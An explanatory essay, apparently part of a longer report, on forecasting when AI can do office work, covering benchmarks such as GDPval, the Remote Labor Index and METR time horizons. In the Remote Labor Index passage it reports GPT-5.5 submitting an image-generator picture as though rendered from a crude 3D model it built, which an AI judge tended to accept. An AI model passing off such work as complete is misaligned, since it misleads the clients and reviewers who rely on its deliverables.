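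Yudkowsky has also argued that the range of human ability is narrow. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, an ordinary person and Einstein are close together, so a machine that matches an ordinary person should surpass Einstein soon afterwards. AI Impacts tested this by looking at how long programs took to cross the human range in particular tasks.

The time programs take to pass through the human range varies greatly by task, and it is not always short. Chess programs took about half a century to get from the level of a human beginner, in the late 1950s, to clear superiority over the best players. Go programs took at least thirty years. Programs that sort photographs into categories took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

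Chess programs took about fifty years to cross the human range because their odds against a given opponent doubled only about once every three years. In the chess rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a beginner has a rating of 800 and a world champion 2,800, the champion's odds against the beginner are 100,000 to one, which is almost 17 doublings. If the odds had doubled every four months, a program would have crossed the same range just as smoothly in five and a half years.

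Progress through the human range can also be uneven. Go programs spent most of their thirty years at amateur level. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

AGI in the sense used here only has to match a trained employee, not the best accountant in the world. This favours earlier arrival than in these games, because the long progression from competent to champion would come afterwards. On the other hand, games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a system can practise them millions of times, which it can't do with a dispute with a supplier.

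### Whether AI capability has a scale

All these comparisons assume that someone can measure how much better one system is than another. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that nobody can do this for AI capability in general. A temperature scale has equal intervals, so the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 21. Test scores don't have equal intervals. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

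Lewis finds that two popular graphs show nearly the same picture on different vertical axes, though one makes progress look steady and the other explosive. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks, rises in roughly a straight line. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, curves steeply upwards. On the task suite used to measure the time horizon, each extra six percentage points of raw score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

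The index has the same problem, because its formula assumes that a model's score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as its capability rises. On that curve, a model that scores 50% is one unit of capability above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is three units above the 27% model. A different curve would fit the data about as well but give different distances between the models.

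Lewis suggests that people take exponentially longer over tasks as the difficulty rises, so an exponential rise in time horizons may reflect a fairly steady gain in ability. If the time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to its successor, Opus 4.6, with 719, would be larger than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

He also questions the apparent acceleration in AI progress that both measures show in 2024. Benchmarks released since then separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times more sharply on average, which would make constant progress look faster. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, which seems fair, since models that reason at length before answering arrived at about the same time and may really have improved faster.

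Much of his argument is convincing, but it weakens forecasts less than it first appears to. Suppose a system's time horizon is 1 hour this year, 2 hours next year and 4 the year after, and a certain job needs a horizon of 64 hours. The growth looks explosive on a graph of hours but is a straight line on a graph of the number of doublings. If the doublings continue, both graphs reach the level the job needs in the same year, because changing the axis doesn't change when the system becomes good enough.

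The choice of scale does matter when someone extends the line. If the doublings continue, the system goes from 4 hours to 64 in four more years, but if it gains 2 hours a year, that takes thirty years. A forecaster has to check which kind of line has better predicted later results, because asking which scale is the true one can't settle the question. The forecaster also has to relate hours on a test to work in an office. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad for this reason. A direct trial against a trained employee avoids the problem, since it needs only a standard to pass.

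### When small gains make a system useful

A smooth improvement can feel sudden to the person using the system. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and errors at different steps are independent. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of completing the task correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% reliability per step, it is about 90%.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Cost of a usable result |
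|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.7% | $415 |
| 98% | 13% | $53 |
| 99% | 37% | $19 |
| 99.5% | 61% | $12 |
| 99.9% | 90% | $7.70 |

The last column uses the earlier prices of $2 for an attempt and $5 for a check, compared with $20 for an employee to do the task alone. Between 98% and 99%, the system goes from far too expensive to slightly cheaper than the employee. Anyone who tried it at 96% would have dismissed it as useless, but it would be worth buying once the error rate had halved twice.

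Published scores can move in the same way. Infobae reports that Christiano, in his lectures, cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, on which the share of acceptable results rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. On the simple model above, cutting the error rate per step to a quarter would be enough to produce that rise. That does not prove that reliability was the cause, because the models may also have learned to do new things.

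Real tasks are also easier than the model implies, because an agent can correct some of its mistakes. An agent with 99% reliability that notices and repairs half its mistakes performs like one with 99.5% reliability, and finishes 61% of the time. But failures tend to repeat, so retrying helps less than the last column shows.

The change is also less abrupt for a whole office than for a single task, because tasks differ in length. If an office has equal numbers of tasks with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, a system with 90% reliability per step completes about 12% of them. At 99% it completes about 42%, and at 99.9% about 75%. The short tasks become practical first, and when the hundred-step tasks have become routine, the thousand-step tasks still fail almost two times in three.

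## How much office work AI systems can do now

Those calculations used invented success rates, but researchers have measured real ones. Four of their tests come closest to an office job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index evaluate finished work that someone could hand to a client. APEX-Agents and OSWorld 2.0 also require the system to find information and operate software.

### Documents and freelance projects

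OpenAI created *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare AI with experienced professionals at producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, which would take a professional an average of about seven hours each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a price list.

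Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and a professional, though Grok's work occasionally included its name. When OpenAI published the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the 220 tasks that experts graded. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

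Work that loses on this test is often still acceptable. OpenAI asked more experts to rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in another 23% the new expert preferred the AI's version. But roughly 29% were "bad" or worse, including about 3% for "catastrophic" work, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. An employer may care more about these catastrophic failures than about all the other losses combined.

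*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, most of which a client had already paid for. The projects came mainly from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects had taken 29 hours on average, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators judged whether each AI deliverable was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

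Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026. A Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in the 10 November ranking, almost twice the score of the next model. One version of the ranking by Scale Labs, which helped develop the test, matches the news report's scores for the models in second to fourth place but does not include Fable 5.2, perhaps because that version is older. The figure of around 40% in Christiano's Toronto lectures probably refers to the same result. The 41.3% figure is therefore plausible, but less certain than the July one.

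Some of the rise comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours, provides more than 30 professional applications and has a second AI agent criticise the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. But the original set-up cannot have understated the models' ability by much, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the first round of improvements.

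The test also shows why human graders matter. One project called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. Anyone who opened the model could see that the picture hadn't come from it. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but it accepted too much inadequate work. A firm that uses one AI system to check another could have the same problem.

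### Finding the information and using the software

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the files they need for a task, as people in most offices have to. The researchers' company, Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert labour, hired bankers, management consultants and lawyers to act out projects for five to ten days. They took roles such as partner and associate, exchanged emails and produced documents for an imaginary client. Each project contained an average of 166 files. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by finding the right material in those files. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, when the same folders also held files about another client and other countries' laws.

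Experts who had not written the tasks did 96 of them from scratch to check that they were feasible, taking 1.4 hours per task on average. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, graded the results against about four requirements per task, all of them essential. It agreed with human graders 98.5% of the time. It also had the best score when the benchmark launched in January 2026, meeting every requirement on 24.0% of tasks. It could have favoured its own work, but Vidgen and colleagues checked 84 of its judgements on itself and found only one that was too generous. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February. Later scores should be interpreted with care because the public leaderboard uses the maximum reasoning setting and newer versions of the software (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026).

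Vidgen and colleagues also ran each agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 37% of tasks at least once and failed all eight attempts at the remaining 63%. It passed only 13% every time. If it had had the same 24% chance of passing on every attempt at every task, it would have passed 89% of tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. The gap is good evidence that failures repeat on the same tasks, and that an employer can't make a weak system useful by running it again.

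*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 tasks for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. One task is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement website, find the correct amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and look up missing employee details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. It can resolve one inconsistency in the records only by asking the user, who is simulated by a program that answers from a fixed set of facts.

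Trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and by trying it out, wrote about 90% of the tasks. They are a weaker source than the working professionals used for the other tests. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible. Scoring depends mainly on the final state of the files and websites, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit for checkpoints. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld test, where the median task takes a person only about two minutes. It rarely had trouble clicking buttons or writing code, but agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and handed in work without checking it.

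OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The comparable launch result is 54.8% if this score includes partial credit, or 20.6% if it counts only completed tasks. Either would be a large improvement in a few months, but such a rise in completed tasks would be far more important for employers.

### Why the scores differ so much

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks, passed 23% of APEX-Agents tasks and completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The settings varied slightly between tests, but far too little to explain this range. Several differences in the tests' design matter more.

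| Test | What the system receives | What counts as success | Human time | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A detailed request and the necessary files | An expert prefers the work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | 7 hours on average | 47.6% | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and input files | A client would accept the work, and it is as good as the freelancer's | 29 hours on average | 2.5% | 41.3% (November 2026, from a news report) |
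| APEX-Agents | A request and a large store of files, many of them irrelevant | The work meets every requirement | 1.4 hours on average, in a sample | 24.0% | 30% (February 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A goal and a desktop with several programs | The final state passes every checkpoint | 1.6 hours (median) | 20.6% | 72.6% (OpenAI's figure, which may include partial credit) |

One reason for the gap is that the task's author has already done much of the thinking. A GDPval request may explain where to find a figure, how to approach the problem and how to lay out the result. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter versions that left out such details and were, on average, 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. This is better evidence than a comparison between two tests, since the underlying tasks stayed the same. It also matters a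 great deal for office work, where a manager may ask someone to sort out a client's account without giving any more detail.

Much of the difficulty of the Remote Labor Index lies in the kind of work it tests. Missing context can't explain the low scores, because each project comes with a complete brief. The projects are heavily weighted towards video, product design, architecture and 3D models, where many parts have to agree with one another. Images of a house, for instance, must show the same building from every angle. Failure to make an animated advertisement is little evidence of whether AI could do the work of an accounts department. Even at launch, agents did better at writing reports and collecting data, which are much closer to ordinary office tasks.

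Results also depend on the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% on APEX-Agents, but 39.5% with partial credit. Newer models still show a gap. On *Knowledge Work*, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the test Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. The value of a partly finished task depends on what remains to be done. A report with one weak paragraph needs ten minutes of editing, but an expense claim with the right amount and the wrong employee number has to be processed again from the start.

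Longer tasks are harder for AI systems on some tests, but not on all. GDPval win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, and on OSWorld 2.0 the full completion rate drops almost to zero for the longest workflows. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human working time rose. Agents cannot transcribe a short piece of music, but they can finish some digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours. Forecasts based on time horizons may therefore work better for software than for remote work in general.

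The choice of tasks also affects scores. Task writers for APEX-Agents could make tasks harder after seeing leading models attempt them, so the tasks are probably more difficult than those in a random week at a law firm. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader sample, with more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers covering over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved continuously across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But it included only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, which excludes meetings and phone calls.

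### A researcher's forecasts for his own job

A worker can also test AI on the tasks of one particular job, which avoids having to decide what a typical office task is. The Epoch AI researcher whose three failed trials are described in the opening section did this in February 2026, and forecast when AI would produce work he would use. He gave it a 10% chance of rebuilding the interactive website by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027 or early 2028. For copying a finished article into two publishing systems, he gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. He was least optimistic about writing an article, even with two rounds of comments from staff, and gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

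Writing comes last, which is odd because he finds it easier than building the website. He argues that AI companies have less reason to work on writing and no simple way to measure success. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs and only around 350,000 in writing and editing, at roughly half the pay. Most office work is probably harder to check than software but easier to check than articles.

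He based the website forecast on the trend in software time horizons, and admits that the writing forecast was largely intuition. For publishing, he noted that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, though they were growing about as fast. The publishing forecast now looks rather cautious. Publishing an article takes him about two hours and involves several programs, much like a task in OSWorld 2.0, where scores have risen sharply. But his standard is stricter than a checklist. During the trial, an agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent an article with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

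He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task in the experiment, and a more practised user might have got better results from the same models. He also deliberately chose difficult tasks. He thinks AI will take over large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, and that his job will last only a few years after that.

### How much of an office job the tests cover

Of the four tests in the opening section (range, quality, learning and cost), AI systems score best on quality, specifically for self-contained work. When the data are clean and the instructions complete, they can already do much of the work of the accounts employee described in that section, such as filling in a spreadsheet, explaining the gap between two lists or drafting a polite message. GDPval compares them with people who have an average of 14 years' experience, a higher standard than the trained employee in the definition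 of AGI. By early 2026 the best model met that standard in about three cases out of four.

Benchmarks only partly cover the other parts of her job. APEX-Agents and OSWorld 2.0 include searching through disorganised files and moving between programs, and OSWorld 2.0 adds new messages and questions to the user. She does this kind of work every day when she matches an invoice to an order or finds out why a payment doesn't agree. The best systems completed less than a third of such tasks in the first half of 2026. They have improved since, but the newer scores don't yet show how often they finish a whole task.

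None of these tests gives an agent a responsibility that lasts for weeks, such as pursuing a customer who pays late without driving the customer away. They also include almost no dealing with colleagues. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that need contact with the client. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 answers questions, but it never gets annoyed, forgets what it said or asks for something else. Recovery from errors is tested only within a single task, so the tests don't cover problems that surface later, such as having to explain to a supplier why a payment went to the wrong account a month ago. Even within a single task the results are poor, since agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes.

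These gaps could account for a large part of the working week. Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time, and the core activities of their profession took up only 47% of it. The rest went to learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. An AI system would not need to reproduce all of that, because some meetings exist only to keep people informed of one another's work. But even a perfect score on the core tasks would not show that it could do most of the job.

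Whether AI saves money depends heavily on the cost of checking its work. On GDPval, an expert's time for a task cost $361 on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt cost $86, while GPT-5's fee was under a dollar. An expert could try the model once and do the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5, which succeeded 39% of the time, this would lower the average cost to about $307. At a success rate of 74% and the same review cost, the average would be about $180 plus the model's fee. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5% of the time, the average would rise to about $402, so the firm would spend less without it. These estimates leave out the damage from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

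Running a model on the Remote Labor Index can be expensive. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project had reached that cap, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, while clients paid an average of $633 per project. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the figure would be about $360, excluding the cost of checking the work.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether agents learn from experience, because they start every task in these tests with no memory of the last one. An agent could ask fifty times why a supplier's invoices never match the orders without lowering its score, whereas a new accounts employee who asked on Monday would still know the answer on Friday.

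## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Estimating when AI will be able to do most of an office job requires test scores from more than a single month. But scores are hard to compare over time, because models soon reach the top of each test and their scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a model's ability as a length of human work, called its time horizon, which has no maximum.

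### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a short program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing share trades takes eight hours. A program scores every result.

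The researchers first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the average time of its successful attempts.

AI agents then try the same tasks, and the researchers record how often each agent succeeds. For each model they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises. One way to write it is

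*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which (*t*/*h*)ᵏ equals one quarter. Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86.

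A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore fails at some shorter tasks and succeeds at some longer ones. With *k* at 0.86, it succeeds on about 92% of tasks that take a person an hour and about 12% of those that take a month.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

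### The series so far

METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses this method, but with a larger set of tasks. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The rows mix two versions of the task set, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
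| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measurement) | about 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and thought growth might have sped up in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 210 days for the long-run trend, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. By early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

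The LessWrong post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, a developer can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning without a much larger budget, but once it is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

The latest data points are also very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few to show where its ability ends. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the central estimates imply a doubling time of 3.4 months, but the low and high ends of the interval imply 4.8 and 2.1 months. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, notes that METR gave a similar warning about noise for Mythos Preview.

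The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for that model, about the same as for older ones. The model had improved at long tasks without becoming noticeably more dependable on short ones, and an employer would probably care more about the short ones.

### From sixteen hours to a month

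A 167-hour working month is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings. Starting from the model's 80% horizon, which was about 3.1 hours, it would take 5.8 doublings. The table counts forward from May 2026.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
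| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

All four dates fall at least seven years before the end of 2036. The 50% dates are also earlier than those in the 2025 paper, which projected month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if growth returned to the old seven-month rate, the higher starting point would put month-long tasks before late 2028.

One estimate for the successors to Claude Mythos Preview fits the same trend. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026). Six months of growth from 16 hours would give 29 hours at the slower rate and 45 at the faster one. The estimate only weakly confirms the trend, because the conversion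 from index points to hours relies on the earlier relationship between them.

Office work doesn't consist of month-long software projects, although a month is a convenient target. The accounts employee in the opening section spends about two and a half minutes on an invoice, and her employer needs nearly all of them to be right. If the logistic curve holds far from its midpoint, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. Raising that to a full working day would take another 6.8 doublings, or 27 months at the faster rate and 48 at the slower. Few forecasters quote a 99% horizon, because a test with 170 tasks can hardly measure it. A single faulty task that nobody can complete would account for more than half of the failures allowed at that level.

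### How far to trust the human times

Everything above depends on how long people took to do the tasks. People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the two groups of longer tasks, and METR's averages leave out the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, finds that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that people often fail is effectively longer than the average successful attempt. If all the recorded times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

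The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the dates in the table by five months at the faster rate and eight months at the slower one.

METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR's line.

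METR's results depend more on whose times it measures than on how it averages them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a skilled outsider eight hours might therefore take an experienced employee between half an hour and an hour and a half. An employer deciding whether to replace that employee should use the employee's time, which makes AI's time horizon look much shorter.

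*The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. The objection has some force, since a computer can almost instantly add up ten thousand numbers that would take a person days, and AI systems have failed for years at some things people do at a glance. On the Remote Labor Index, as the previous section described, success did not fall as human working time increased. But METR needs only a rough relationship within software work, where longer tasks do tend to be harder for models. The objection is much stronger when someone applies METR's figures in hours to design or negotiation.

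One of the METR tasks described in the essay superficially resembles office work. The model has to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies and avoids duplicates, which took people almost 24 hours. The task comes with 3,000 words of instructions. An accounts employee isn't given such detailed instructions for matching a payment, and working out what they should be is a large part of her job.

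Witkin mainly objects that such tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements, no other people or agents take part, few tasks limit the resources a model can use, and very few penalise a mistake. To test whether this affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is the best evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy work. However, it comes from early 2025, when the best model's horizon was under an hour, and every messy task was still scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out a considerably slower trend across a real software engineer's work.

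Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* therefore objected when readers took the original paper as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. The paper made the narrower prediction that AI would automate many month-long software tasks in that time.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. It covers publicly available models and concentrates on skills that would help speed up AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable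 Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Ability is still growing exponentially on some kinds of work, mainly those with results that a computer can check.

The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, and measuring them instead would be expensive. Timing three people on one month-long task would take 501 hours, about a fifth of all the human working time behind the 2025 paper. If half of the people failed, as in the earlier tests, METR would need to pay six to get three completed times. Estimates are much cheaper, but errors in them directly affect the horizon. If estimators consistently thought month-long tasks took two months, a model that could do them would appear to have a horizon twice as long as its real one.

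METR also gave models two kinds of task that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have nevertheless improved at designing tests. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas a year earlier the best were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a competent attempt is enough to meet the bar, while a useful design requires an idea that an experienced team had not already had. Two verbal ratings a year apart show the direction of change but are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work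 that is hard to verify.

An employee designing a test has to guess what colleagues will find informative, and learns whether the guess was right only when they use the test. Planning a report for a finance director is similar. Matching invoices is much closer to the tasks on which the exponential trend continues. Extrapolating that trend therefore supports a forecast for part of an office job but gives little evidence about the rest, especially if AI's judgement improves more slowly because training needs work that can be scored quickly.

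In July 2026 METR proposed another way to compare people and AI agents, for work that has no simple pass or fail. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, for each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Above $3,300, a person was the better investment. That sum would buy 22 hours of human work at the same wage, which is close to the 50% time horizon at the time, but METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the easy ideas in the contest had already been used.

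### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI can also look at the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers its researchers' work from March to October. Over that period, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

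So agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the task length at which agents reach a given success rate, in the range of around 25% to 35%, more than doubled in seven months. This comparison doesn't rely on a fitted curve or outside contractors, and it is good evidence that improvements on benchmarks have carried over to real work.

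The level is less impressive. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its own figures showed that agents failed about two thirds of the tasks that take most of a day.

Results also vary widely by kind of work. The figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, for technical questions and training environments, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* on the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

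| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs models for users | 25% |

Some of these are broad areas and others are particular jobs, so they may overlap. Communication and analysis are more like office work than the software jobs at the bottom are, which is mildly encouraging for office automation. But answering a question is usually quicker than building software, so part of the spread may reflect task length.

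OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise in success rates understates the improvement if staff now delegate harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. TechRadar adds that agents often need close supervision because work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

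### Naam's thirty-three-fold gap

Naam thinks these data discredit the usual extrapolations. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. For comparison, he converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, using the rule that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The converted horizon is 33 times longer than the real one at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. He finds that *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

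A constant gap would delay the forecast without undermining it. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 35 months at a seven-month one. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, agents would need 9.3 doublings to reach a real 80% horizon of one month. They would get there in late 2029 at the faster rate and in early 2032 at the slower. Naam himself points out that exponential growth closes even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings.

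A growing gap undermines the forecast far more than a constant one. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real one every twelve, a 33-fold gap becomes 132-fold in a year, because the first horizon grows eightfold and the second only twofold. A forecaster then has to use the slower trend instead of the benchmark's to estimate when agents will be able to do a month of real work. Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

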